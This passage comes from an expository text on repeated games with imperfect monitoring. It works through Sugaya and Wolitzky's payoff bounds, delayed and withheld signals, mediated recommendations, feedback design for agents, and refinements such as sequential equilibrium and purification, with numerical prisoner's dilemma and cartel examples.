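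If each round's signals may depend only on that round's actions, the bound is still exact when the players also receive correlated signals before the first round and can talk publicly before every round. They use these initial signals and their conversation to replace the mediator. The hidden punishment is the hardest part to reproduce, because a player must switch to punishing the other without realising it.

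With three or more players, the theorem fails because several players may be tempted to deviate at the same time, and the mediator can't base its advice only on what each of them already knew. In the five-player game, for example, players 3 and 4 both become better informed about when to deviate. Noisy monitoring still can't do much better than mediated perfect monitoring if the players are moderately patient, because its advantage is at most proportional to 1 − δ. Part of the theorem also still holds when all but one of the players have the same payoffs. In a game between one firm and many identical consumers, for example, the consumers' best payoff under mediated perfect monitoring is at least as high as under any private monitoring.

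### A bound for any number of players

Sugaya and Wolitzky published a more general bound in 2018 that holds for any number of players and any discount factor. Its proof uses only the fact that a player can always ignore what they know.

Fix any monitoring structure and any Nash equilibrium. Let vᵢ,ₜ be player i's payoff from round t onwards, scaled by 1 − δ as usual, and let h be any private history that i might have at that point. Player i could switch to some action aᵢ′ today and then secure at least mᵢ. For almost every history that arises in equilibrium, obedience therefore requires

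E[vᵢ,ₜ | h] ≥ (1 − δ) max over aᵢ′ of E[uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) | h] + δmᵢ.

This inequality depends on the monitoring structure, because the signals determine which histories are possible and what each one reveals. To remove that dependence, we average both sides over all of player i's possible histories. The left side becomes i's expected payoff from round t onwards, calculated before the game begins. The right side contains the average of the best payoffs i could get after each history.

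By Jensen's inequality, the average of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. For example, suppose an opponent goes left or right with equal probability and a player earns 4 by matching and 0 otherwise. A player who learns the direction first earns 4, while one who doesn't averages 2. A deviator who uses the signals can't do worse than one who picks a single action for all histories.

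Let αₜ be the overall distribution of actions in round t, and let bᵢ(αₜ) be the most that player i could earn today with one fixed action while the others follow αₜ. The inequality becomes

vᵢ,ₜ ≥ (1 − δ)bᵢ(αₜ) + δmᵢ.

This condition does not involve the signals, and every equilibrium under every monitoring structure must satisfy it for each player and each round. Sugaya and Wolitzky write V*(δ) for the set of payoffs that can be produced by some sequence α₁, α₂, … satisfying the condition. This set contains every Nash equilibrium and communication equilibrium payoff, whatever the monitoring.

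We can think of V*(δ) as describing a game in which players learn nothing useful for planning a deviation. If δ were 0, the condition would define a coarse correlated equilibrium, where players must accept or reject a plan before hearing their part in it.

The set also has a simple recursive form. A payoff v belongs to B*(W) if there are an action distribution α and a single promise w in W such that

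v = (1 − δ)u(α) + δw, and

vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)bᵢ(α) + δmᵢ for every player i.

Applying B* repeatedly to the feasible set gives V*(δ). Each step needs only one promise, rather than one for every signal or action profile. In a symmetric game, the best symmetric payoff is easier to find, because some symmetric distribution α achieves it when repeated in every round.

This bound depends only on payoffs and patience, while Awaya and Krishna's also depends on the quality of the monitoring. An analyst who knows the signals are poor can rule out any payoff that violates either bound.

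### When the general bound is too generous

The general bound does not depend on the players' information, which makes it simple but sometimes too high. Sugaya and Wolitzky show this with a small game, given here with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| Player 2's action | Player 1 plays T | Player 1 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| R | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 always gains 1 today by switching from L to R. The best possible future is worth 2 per round and the worst punishment is worth 0, so player 2 never plays L if 1 − δ > 2δ, or δ < 1/3. Player 1 earns something only when player 2 plays L, so in that case player 1 gets 0 under every monitoring structure.

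Yet V*(δ) contains the payoffs (1/2, 3/2) whenever δ is at least 1/4. These payoffs result from playing T in every round with L and R equally likely. Averaged over the two recommendations, player 2 gains only 1/2 from always playing R, and the threat of losing 3/2 per round deters this. In a real game, player 2 would know when the recommendation was L and could then gain 1 by playing R instead.

A tighter version of the bound requires obedience to be worthwhile after each recommended action separately, which removes the false payoff here. Sugaya and Wolitzky also describe bounds in which players remember their last T actions. These get tighter as T grows, but they soon become impractical to calculate because the available promises depend on the remembered actions.

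The original bound is exact if players must approve a lottery before learning its result. In this version, a mediator publicly proposes a distribution of actions, and each player either lets the mediator choose their action from it or picks one themselves. Player 2 would approve or reject a coin toss between L and R without seeing the result. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that such a mediator can reach or approach every payoff in V*(δ) if the players are patient enough, but they consider it unrealistic to assume that players can observe one another's lotteries.

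The more useful exception is a class called concave games. Players choose from a continuous range of actions, payoffs are concave in all the actions together, and the gain from deviating is larger when the others' actions are more random. Replacing a lottery with its average action then raises payoffs and reduces the gain from deviating, so the best equilibrium has no randomness. Perfect monitoring does no harm in such an equilibrium, since everyone already knows what the others will do. If subgame-perfect equilibria can also hold each deviator to the minmax payoff, perfect monitoring reaches the efficient edge of V*(δ), and no other monitoring structure can improve on it.

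A slightly weaker version of the condition covers symmetric equilibria in standard models of competition with linear demand. Suppose n firms with no costs choose quantities, and the price is b minus their total output. To earn the monopoly profit, each firm produces b/(2n). A firm that deviates gets its best one-round profit and then nothing, because its rivals can flood the market. Substituting these profits into the inequality shows that the firms can sustain the monopoly output only if

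δ ≥ [(n − 1)/(n + 1)]².

This threshold is 1/9 for two firms and 4/9 for five. Below it, no exchange of information can support the full monopoly profit. Above it, the firms need only see one another's output. The home-market cartels in the previous section don't contradict this result, because their game isn't concave. The firm with the lowest price makes every sale, so a tiny price change can cause a large jump in profit.

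### The prisoner's dilemma under any monitoring

The general bound gives a clear answer for the prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l. A player therefore gains g by defecting when the other cooperates, and l by defecting when the other defects.

The game is symmetric, so we need to consider only one distribution, repeated in every round. Let x be the probability of CC and y the probability of each of CD and DC. A player's average payoff is x + (1 + g − l)y. The opponent cooperates with probability x + y, so a player who always defects gets (1 + g)(x + y) today. The minmax payoff is 0, and the condition is therefore

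x + (1 + g − l)y ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g)(x + y).

If g is at most l, the left side is at most x + y. The condition can hold with some cooperation only if 1 ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g), which is the same as

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Below this threshold, both players get 0 in every equilibrium under every monitoring structure, while at or above it, perfect monitoring supports permanent cooperation. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma from the section on public signals, g and l were both 0.5, so the threshold is 1/3. With the sharp signal, cooperation in a strongly symmetric equilibrium required δ of at least 0.54. Better monitoring could therefore help players whose δ is between 1/3 and 0.54, but not those whose δ is below 1/3.

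If g is greater than l, some cooperation may be possible even when δ is below g/(1 + g). A player gains less by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, so the players can reduce the average temptation to defect by sometimes having only one of them cooperate. No monitoring structure supports any cooperation if δ is below l/(1 + g).

For example, let g = 1, l = 0.5 and δ = 0.4. Permanent cooperation would require δ of at least 0.5. The condition becomes

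x + 1.5y ≥ 1.2(x + y), or y ≥ 2x/3.

The average payoff is x + 1.5y, and the probabilities satisfy x + 2y ≤ 1. The players should never both defect, and they should use no more one-sided cooperation than the condition requires. This gives the following distribution.

| Actions | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/7 | 1, 1 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 2/7 | −0.5, 2 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 2/7 | 2, −0.5 |
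| Both defect | 0 | 0, 0 |

Each player's average payoff is 3/7 + 1.5 × 2/7 = 6/7, or about 0.857. A player who always defects gets 2 × 5/7 = 10/7 today and 0 afterwards, for a discounted average of 0.6 × 10/7 = 6/7, so the threat of punishment is just enough to deter this.

For comparison, the best symmetric payoff under perfect monitoring with a public lottery is 0.75, according to a 1991 result by Stahl that Sugaya and Wolitzky cite. The players can earn this by tossing a coin each round to decide which of them cooperates alone. The chosen player gives up 0.5 today, with weight 0.6, to protect a future worth 0.75, with weight 0.4, so the weighted loss and the weighted gain both equal 0.3.

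The true maximum under any monitoring may lie between 0.75 and 0.857. Suppose a mediator privately recommends actions using the probabilities in the table. A player told to cooperate infers that the opponent is also cooperating with probability 3/5, so defecting gains 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 0.5 = 0.8 today. Today's payoff has weight 0.6, so this gain counts for 0.48, while losing a future worth 6/7 counts for only 0.34. The mediator would therefore have to promise more to players told to cooperate and less to those told to defect.

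Mediated perfect monitoring can't support an average payoff of exactly 6/7. A player who cooperated alone would need 12/7 from the next round onwards while the defector got 0, and the stage game allows slightly less, at most 5/3, when the defector gets 0. Since δ is below this game's δ* of 0.5, the two-player theorem doesn't rule out a noisier structure that does better.

### When better communication can't replace better monitoring

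These bounds assume that the mediator sees every action. A mediator who sees only noisy results may achieve much less, even with the best possible messages. *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (Vong, 2025) finds the best messages for one such game at a fixed δ.

A long-lived worker meets a new client in each round. The client accepts or rejects the worker, and an accepted worker secretly chooses to work or shirk. Everyone sees whether the result is good, which has probability p if the worker works and q if the worker shirks. The worker earns w by working, w + r by shirking and 0 if rejected. Clients want to accept only if the worker is likely enough to work.

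Without a mediator, the worker's highest equilibrium payoff is w − r/(L − 1) if the worker is patient enough, where L = (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is the same formula as in the noisy prisoner's dilemma. With w = 1, r = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, it again gives 0.875. The worker loses r/(L − 1) because rejections after bad results sometimes punish a worker who tried hard.

The best mediator reduces this loss by at first hiding from the clients what it tells the worker. While the worker's promised payoff is high, the mediator sometimes tells the worker that shirking will go unpunished and at other times asks for effort. The clients accept because effort is likely enough. The chance to shirk unpunished makes the job more valuable to the worker, who then has more to lose, so the mediator needs fewer rejections to motivate effort. After enough unlucky results, the promised payoff falls too low for the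 mediator to permit shirking, and from then on public messages work just as well. Both the worker and the average client gain from this arrangement if and only if the worker is patient enough.

Vong proves that even with this mediator, the equilibrium value stays below the best feasible value by at least a fixed amount, however patient the worker is. If the mediator could see effort directly, it could punish only actual shirking. With the same numbers, the worker would then work in every round, with no rejections, whenever δ is at least 1/3.

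## Deciding whether to withhold or delay signals

Whoever controls the signals about past actions can also choose when to release them. An auditor might report after every round, once a year or never. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma from the section on public signals, false alarms from the blunt signal limit strongly symmetric play to a payoff of 0.875 per round instead of 1, however patient the players are. Releasing the same signals later reduces this loss.

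### Reporting on several rounds at once

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who receive accumulated information after a lag. To see how a lag can help, suppose that players see the signals from two consecutive rounds only after both rounds end. They cooperate in both rounds and punish only if both signals were bad. The blunt signal is good with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation and 0.5 after one defection, and defecting gains 0.5.

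If both players cooperate throughout, the chance of two bad signals is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If one player defects in one round, the chance is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Defecting raises the chance of punishment by 0.04, so to offset the gain of 0.5 from defecting, the punishment must reduce a player's payoff by 0.5/0.04 = 12.5, ignoring discounting within the block. Players who cooperate expect to lose 0.01 × 12.5 = 0.125 per block, or about 0.063 per round.

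With immediate reports, the expected punishment is also 0.125, but the players bear it in every round. In the block, they bear it only once, and the same punishment deters a defection in either round. It also deters a player from defecting in both rounds, which would gain 1 but raise the chance of punishment by 0.24, for an expected loss of 3.

If players punish only when all T signals in a block of T rounds are bad, the loss per round is g(1 − p)/[T(p − q)] and the punishment must lower a player's payoff by g/[(p − q)(1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹]. The last column below accounts for discounting within the block.

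| Rounds in the block | Chance of punishing cooperators | Cost of the punishment | Loss per round | Lowest δ for this plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 12.5 | 0.063 | 0.935 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 125 | 0.042 | 0.9925 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,250 | 0.031 | 0.9992 |

Each extra round makes the necessary punishment ten times larger, because a run of bad signals becomes ten times rarer. The harshest punishment available is permanent defection, which lowers a player's payoff by roughly 1/(1 − δ). If a round lasts a month, the three-round plan works only for players who discount the future by less than about 9% a year, and the four-round plan only for those who discount it by less than 1%.

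Players who aren't patient enough for the two-round plan can sometimes use a milder version. When δ = 0.9, they can defect forever after two bad signals and, with probability 0.09, after one. Each then earns about 0.90, more than the 0.875 from immediate reports. But when δ = 0.6, the delay prevents cooperation in the first round of a block. A player's future is worth at most 2.5, so a first-round defector expects to lose at most 0.6² × 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.36, which is less than the gain of 0.5. Immediate reports barely support cooperation at that δ.

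These calculations fit the general result of Pearce and colleagues, who compare a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and a shorter reporting lag. With perfect monitoring, all three changes are equivalent. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

### What happens if the news leaks

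The two-round plan fails if a player sees the first signal before choosing an action in the second round. After a good first signal, the block can no longer end in punishment, so the player defects. After a bad first signal, defecting would raise the chance of punishment by 0.4, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 12.5 = 5, which is ten times the loss needed to deter defection.

A player who hasn't seen the signal faces the average of these two cases, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is exactly enough to deter defection. The delay works by pooling information sets, as in the earlier examples where an extra private signal removed equilibria. Payoffs must also be delayed if they would reveal the signals.

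### How much secrecy can gain

Delay is only one way to withhold signals. To find the most that any such scheme could achieve, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, compare two versions of a repeated game. In the public game, all players see the signal and play a perfect public equilibrium. In the blind game, only a mediator sees the signal and privately recommends actions to the players. This mediator sees the same noisy signals that players see in the public game, unlike the omniscient mediator of the previous section.

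The blind game supports every payoff that the public game does, and usually more. Calculating the difference at a fixed δ is generally intractable, so Sugaya and Wolitzky ask how quickly the loss relative to an efficient payoff disappears as δ approaches 1. Their comparison relies on three main conditions:

- Every signal can occur after every action profile, which excludes perfect monitoring.
- The signals make it possible to deter one player's deviations by transferring payoffs to or from another player, without changing the other player's incentives.
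- The efficient payoff is not already a correlated equilibrium payoff of the stage game.

When each player has finitely many actions, the loss in the public game is proportional to (1 − δ)^½. In the blind game, it can shrink no faster than

[(1 − δ) / (−log(1 − δ))]^½.

The logarithm grows so slowly that it makes little difference. If δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the first formula falls by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of about 14. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the second rate is attainable in a one-sided prisoner's dilemma, so the logarithm can't be removed from the bound.

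The square root comes from the shape of the set of feasible payoffs, which has corners when there are finitely many actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, (1, 1) is a corner. Giving player 2 an extra 0.1 from there lowers player 1's payoff by at least 0.3, so even small transfers waste something. If players choose from a continuous range of actions and the boundary of the set is smoothly curved, small transfers waste almost nothing. The loss is then proportional to 1 − δ in both games, and secrecy can reduce it only by a constant factor. In a standard class of problems with one employer and one worker, secrecy doesn't reduce it even by a constant factor.

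A review strategy shows why secrecy gains so little. The mediator collects signals for T rounds, where T is about 1/(1 − δ), and punishes the players if the number of good signals falls z standard deviations below its average. The argument has three steps:

1. A single signal changes the verdict with probability of about φ(z)/√T, where φ is the height of the normal bell curve.
2. The punishment can cost at most about T rounds' worth of payoffs. To deter a defection, the probability in step 1 must therefore be at least about 1/T, which means that φ(z) must be at least about 1/√T.
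3. The chance of punishing players who cooperated is about φ(z)/z. Since z can be at most about √(log T), this chance is at least about 1/√(T log T), which matches the bound for the blind game.

Pooling more signals makes the evidence more accurate but requires larger rewards and punishments. The mediator is then less able to transfer payoffs between players and must destroy more of the payoffs. This loss nearly cancels the benefit of more accurate evidence.

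The result doesn't cover the two-round block, because the blunt signal never shows who defected and so can't support such transfers. Lengthening the blocks brings the loss toward zero, while immediate reports leave it at 0.125 in strongly symmetric play. Sugaya and Wolitzky identify the same feature in other models where secrecy is valuable. In a 1987 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, for example, an agent works for many periods but consumes only at the end, so the employer can't shift rewards between periods. As the number of periods grows, the employer's profit comes close to the highest possible only if there is no feedback.

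A designer should therefore first ask whether the signals identify who deviated. If they do, as with the "suspect 1" and "suspect 2" reports, very patient players lose little when the signals are published. The result is less useful for moderately patient players, such as the home-market cartels that benefited from privacy. Sugaya and Wolitzky caution in an earlier draft, *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* (2023), that the rate ignores constant factors, which may matter more when δ isn't very close to 1.

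### Weak signals and impatient players

Withholding signals can't make up for signals that contain too little information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in every Nash equilibrium of the blind game, and therefore however the players share the signals,

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

All three quantities are averages over the whole game, with later rounds discounted. The payoff variance measures how much the player's stage-game payoff varies during equilibrium play. Detectability measures how much a deviation from a to a′ changes the signal probabilities:

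Σ [p(y | a) − p(y | a′)]² / p(y | a), summed over the signals y.

For a defection from mutual cooperation, it is 0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1 ≈ 1.78 with the blunt signal and about 4.26 with the sharp one.

Now consider a very weak signal, which is good with probability 0.51 if both players cooperate, 0.49 if one defects and 0.47 if both do. Detectability is only 0.0016. Let c be the discounted share of rounds in which a player cooperates. Always defecting would gain that player 0.5c on average, with an average detectability of 0.0016c. Payoffs range from −0.5 to 1.5, so their variance is at most 1. When δ = 0.9, the bound becomes

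0.5c ≤ √(9 × 0.0016c), or c ≤ 0.058.

A player can therefore cooperate in at most about 6% of rounds, whether the players see the signal immediately, later or never. The bounds in the previous section allow permanent cooperation at this δ because they were derived for a designer who can choose any monitoring.

The proof starts from the fact that only variation in future payoffs can deter a defection. The total variation is limited, and because of discounting it must come fairly soon. An equilibrium can create strong incentives in one round by making later play depend heavily on that round's signal, but this weakens incentives in other rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky average over the whole game to obtain a bound that grows with 1/√(1 − δ), whereas earlier methods examined each history separately and gave a weaker bound that grows with 1/(1 − δ).

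The ratio of detectability to the discount rate, 1 − δ, is therefore what matters. If this ratio is close to zero, play is nearly the same as in a one-round game. If it is large, and each player's action generates a separate public signal, equilibria can support essentially every feasible payoff combination that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Halving the detectability of deviations has roughly the same effect as doubling the discount rate.

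### Information per player in large groups

Larger groups generally need more information to cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026) begins with a public signal that reveals only whether everyone cooperated. If players never make mistakes, this one bit is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection always changes the signal.

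Now suppose each player accidentally does the opposite of what they intend 1% of the time. With 1,000 players, even if the other 999 all intend to cooperate, the chance that they all do is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or less than 1 in 20,000. A deliberate defection therefore almost never changes the signal.

In the general model, each player's action leads to an individual outcome with some independent noise, and the public signal Y depends only on the outcomes X. Mutual information measures how much the signal reveals about them:

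I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) is the uncertainty about the outcomes, measured in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the signal. Channel capacity, C, is the largest value of I(X; Y) over all distributions of the players' actions. A signal with K possible values has a capacity of at most log₂ K bits, so the signal in the example has a capacity of at most 1 bit.

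Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is large, where N is the number of players. So for players to cooperate, the information per player, C/N, can't be much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ. For a given δ, a group ten times larger needs about ten times as much information.

Random audits make nearly the best use of limited information. If the monitor publishes each player's outcome with probability C/N, a folk theorem holds as (1 − δ)N log N/C approaches zero. This sufficient condition differs from the necessary one only by a factor of log N.

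Collective punishment is far less effective. When all players' continuation payoffs rise and fall together, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to be exponentially large relative to N. The block plan has this weakness because it punishes everyone after a run of bad signals. Large groups that cooperate tend to punish individuals instead. For example, Quebec's maple syrup federation, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 producers, monitors each member's sales and can impound the syrup of members who break its rules.

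### Hiding success from an employee

Secrecy has a different purpose when a report of success would make someone stop working. *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2025) studies an agent who chooses at every moment whether to work or shirk. Work eventually produces a single signal of success, which only the employer, or principal, sees. The principal commits in advance to an end date, a reward that depends on when success occurs, and a rule for giving feedback.

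In their example, the signal is a success that proves an associate at a professional partnership is good enough to become a partner. The firm values the associate's billable hours, but an associate who learns of the success stops working under the current contract.

The best contract has at most two phases. In the first, the firm gives no feedback and the associate works without a break. In the second, the firm reports success as soon as it occurs. Success in the first phase earns a larger reward.

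We can use the formulas in Ely and colleagues' slides to compare this contract with simpler ones. Suppose that work is worth 1 per month to the firm and costs the associate 0.2, and that success arrives at a constant rate, after one month of work on average. The best silent phase then lasts ln 4 ≈ 1.39 months. The reward is 0.8 for success in that phase and 0.2 afterwards.

| Feedback | Expected months of work | Expected payment | Firm's expected profit |
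|---|---|---|---|
| Always immediate | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| None until the best end date | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Silence for 1.39 months, then immediate | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Silence produces more work but makes each month of work more expensive, because an associate who may already have succeeded needs a larger reward to continue. The cost also depends on when the silence occurs. A larger reward for later success makes it more tempting to take a break now, so the firm must raise earlier rewards as well. Ely and colleagues call this the "backward compounding effect". Putting the silence at the beginning minimizes this effect because there are no earlier rewards to raise.

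If the probability of success per unit of work rises too much over time, the principal may need a period of partial disclosure between silence and full transparency. The two-phase policy also requires the principal to be free to set the rewards, because the best feedback for a fixed reward schedule is generally more complicated. If the agent can succeed more than once, Ely and colleagues find that the principal should always report success immediately and pay the same reward each time.

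### Hiding instructions instead of results

A mediator can also improve incentives by hiding what it told a player to do, even when everyone sees every result. In Vong's model of a long-lived worker and a series of one-time clients, introduced in the previous section, the mediator is a firm that makes the worker's future depend on both the result and an earlier private instruction. A later version of the paper is named after this mechanism, *Dynamic Correlation as an Incentive Device*.

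When the firm secretly permits shirking, the worker's promised payoff stays the same whatever the result. When it asks for effort, the promised payoff rises to its maximum after a good result and falls just enough after a bad one to make effort worthwhile. A manager might give permission by telling the worker that nobody will evaluate today's output, or by extending a deadline.

How the firm later treats a bad result must depend on the instruction it gave. Suppose instead that the firm chose today's instruction at random but treated a bad result the same way after either one. The worker would face the same choice after both instructions and would follow both only if effort and shirking were equally attractive, so permission to shirk would add no value.

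To see how much this link can gain, let clients gain 3 from a good result and lose 7 from a bad one. With the earlier probabilities of a good result, 0.9 after effort and 0.5 after shirking, they expect 2 from effort and −2 from shirking, so they accept if the probability of effort, α, is at least 1/2. The worker again earns w = 1 by working and r = 0.5 more by shirking, so punishing bad luck still costs k = 0.125 for each round of effort. According to Vong's formula, the worker's highest payoff is

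w + (1 − α)r − αk = 1 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 1.1875,

compared with 0.875 without a mediator. The mediator also lowers the δ at which clients can ever accept the worker from about 0.59 to 0.51.

Neither payoff depends on δ once the worker is patient enough, so the advantage doesn't disappear as δ approaches 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result about small gains doesn't apply, because a client who stays for one round can't receive or give up payoffs in later ones. In the equilibrium that is best for the worker, the firm asks for effort only half the time at first, and the earliest clients expect only to break even.

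## Checking that the equilibria survive stricter tests

Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which the main theorem on expansions uses, requires only that nobody gains by deviating alone. A plan can meet this condition even if it relies on threats of punishment that nobody would carry out, on players knowing each other's preferences exactly, or on everyone reading a public signal the same way. Stricter tests show which plans have these weaknesses.

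### Punishments that players would carry out

If player 2 sees the first move in the two-move game, B followed by R is still a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on player 2's empty threat to answer T with R, which would be against player 2's own interest.

When players don't see everything that has happened, a test for empty threats has to specify what they believe. A weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium gives each player a belief about the past at every private history and imposes two conditions:

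- Each player's strategy is optimal at every history, given that belief.
- Beliefs follow Bayes' rule after every history that has positive probability in equilibrium.

These conditions don't restrict beliefs after a surprise. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, define a stricter concept, conditional-probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It derives all the players' beliefs from a single system of conditional probabilities β, which covers even events of probability zero and satisfies

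β(X | Z) = β(X | Y) β(Y | Z) whenever Z contains Y and Y contains X.

Players with the same information must therefore have the same beliefs, even after a surprise.

We can apply these tests to the coin toss that gives player 1 an average of 5/2. Player 2 sees l if player 1 followed the coin and r if not, and is supposed to punish r by playing R. In equilibrium r never occurs, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what player 2 should then believe about player 1's action. Player 2 plays R after r only if B seems at least as likely as T. Both concepts allow this belief. It is also plausible, because if player 1 is equally likely to disobey the coin in either direction, T and B are equally likely after r.

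We can make the punishment more secure by changing the signals slightly, so that player 2 sees r only when the coin selected T and player 1 played B, and sees l otherwise. Player 1 still has no reason to disobey when the coin selects B, because B gives a payoff of 3 and T gives at most 2. After seeing r, player 2 now knows that player 1 played B, so R is strictly better than L.

### Limiting what the mediator may recommend

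Makris and Renou extend their theorem to both concepts. The omniscient mediator now needs a mediation range, which lists the actions it may recommend to a player after each private history. Players must be willing to obey every recommendation in the range, including those never made in equilibrium. If the mediator could recommend any action, this requirement would be impossible to meet, since no player would obey a recommendation to play C in the last round of the C, D, P game.

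With these ranges, a weak perfect BCE requires obedience to be optimal under beliefs that meet the weak perfect Bayesian conditions. A sequential BCE requires the same under a system of conditional probabilities. The two theorems are

weak perfect BCE(Γ) = ⋃ weak perfect Bayesian equilibria of Γ_π, and

sequential BCE(Γ) = ⋃ conditional-probability perfect Bayesian equilibria of Γ_π,

where both unions run over every expansion Γ_π of the base game. The proof is almost the same as before, because a revelation principle holds for each concept.

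The analyst can find the sequential BCE outcomes by working backward from the last stage to remove codominated actions, then solving the obedience inequalities for the game that remains. An action is codominated if no belief consistent with a player's own information could make it optimal, assuming that nobody will play a codominated action later.

In the two-move game, ruling out codominated actions removes nothing if player 2 has no base signal, because L is optimal when T is likely and R is optimal when B is likely. All four corners of the payoff set survive. If player 2 sees the first move in the base game, R is codominated after T and L is codominated after B. Only the outcome TL remains, whereas Bayes–Nash equilibrium also allowed BR.

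The test still places few limits on beliefs. In the earlier bargaining example, it allows an uninformed buyer to keep treating any unexpected price as a sign that the object has its lower value. Makris and Renou show that a sequential BCE can therefore produce any division that totals at most 4, gives the buyer at least 0 and gives the seller at least an amount just under 2.

### When recommendations are not enough

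Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, is stricter still. It requires players' beliefs to be the limit of those they would form if everyone occasionally made independent mistakes, as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the communication revelation principle fails for this concept, because some outcomes require a mediator who can tell players more than which action to play.

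In their example, player 1 chooses A, B or C and then privately learns whether a random state is n or p, which are equally likely. The mediator chooses A or B. Player 2 sees only whether the two choices differ, and decides whether to punish player 1. Player 1 gains 1 if the choices differ, loses 1 if punished and loses 3 by choosing C. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, unless player 1 chose C and the state is p, in which case player 2 loses nothing.

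The mediator wants to match player 1's choice, with A and B equally likely, and have player 2 punish any mismatch. Player 2 will punish only if certain that player 1 chose C and the state is p. The mediator can't recommend C, because player 1 would never obey. Player 1 might choose C by mistake, but would then report whichever state made punishment less likely. To get an honest report from player 1, the mediator must make punishment equally likely in both states. Player 2 then believes p has probability at most 1/2 and doesn't punish.

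An extra message, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call a "free pass", solves the problem. Very rarely, the mediator promises player 1 that it will ignore any report, so player 1 has no reason to lie, even after choosing C. Even more rarely, the mediator breaks this promise and recommends punishment after a report of C and p. Suppose each of these three mistakes (the pass, the choice of C and the broken promise) has probability 1/k, while mistakes without a pass have probability 1/k⁴. A recommendation to punish is then about k times as likely to come from a broken promise as from a mistake without a pass. As k grows, player 2 becomes certain that punishing won't lower its own payoff.

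The failure matters less for repeated games because the principle still holds for games of pure moral hazard, which include finitely repeated games with complete information. In games of pure moral hazard, payoffs add up across periods, signals don't affect payoffs, and each period's signals depend only on the latest actions. The actions that some belief can justify are the same after every history, so the mediator doesn't need honest reports about the past to justify a punishment.

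The principle also holds if no player can be certain that another has deviated, as with the noisy public signals in the prisoner's dilemma. In that case, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the principle also holds for games with a single player, games in which players only report private information, and a class of social learning games.

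In all other multistage games, an outcome is possible in sequential equilibrium with some communication system if and only if it is possible in a Nash equilibrium where players report honestly, obey and never play codominated actions. Producing such an outcome may require one extra message per player in each period, but the analyst can calculate the set of possible outcomes without that message.

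This replacement assumes that the mediator can make mistakes. In an expansion, the rule that generates the signals is part of the game, so players can't attribute a surprising signal to a mediator's mistake and must conclude that somebody deviated. Makris and Renou therefore leave sequential equilibrium out of their theorems, but a designer can still check directly whether a particular plan meets this standard. The revised coin toss does, because r can occur only if player 1 played B.

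### Small private differences in preferences

Game theorists usually assume that players know one another's payoffs exactly. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that this assumption is often harmless when studying equilibria in which players randomize. If each player's payoffs vary slightly and privately, each player has a single best action for almost every possible set of payoffs, and the mixture of these actions across possible payoffs approximates the original randomization.

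*Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games* (Barton, 2026) studies an important exception. When players' preferences vary in small, random ways that only they can see, they won't base their actions on information unless it affects their own payoffs or helps them predict what others will do. Otherwise, the information doesn't change any action's expected payoff. The random variation means that two actions tie exactly with probability zero, so the player has one best action and takes it whatever the information was.

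Barton's public goods game shows how this can affect punishment. Two partners can each contribute up to 1 to a joint fund in every round, and each unit is worth 0.8 to each of them, so a partner who contributes a unit loses 0.2 on balance. Both start by contributing 1, and in later rounds each holds back half as much as the other did in the previous round. With δ = 0.5, holding back a unit raises a partner's payoff by 0.2 this round and lowers it by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 in the next. Any contribution therefore gives a partner the same total payoff, so both are willing to punish exactly as planned.

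Now suppose the value of a unit varies a little from round to round and each partner sees only their own value. A partner contributes everything if they value it at 0.81 that round and nothing if they value it at 0.79, whatever the other did before. Neither partner responds to a shortfall any more, so the reason to contribute disappears.

Barton derives several results for games in which players have a noisy public signal and independent private ones:

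- If players don't let their actions depend on their private preferences, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a perfect public equilibrium.
- In a perfect public equilibrium, players respond only to information that others also respond to.
- Belief-free equilibria, in which players are willing to follow the plan whatever the others have seen, can only produce stage-game equilibria in the rounds where they have this property.

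The first result holds because players who follow a known, non-random plan already know what the others did. They learn nothing new about those actions from a private signal, and because it is independent of the others' signals, it doesn't help them predict the others' next actions either. Non-random private strategies were already known to add nothing when players have only a public signal, and Barton extends this to players with private signals.

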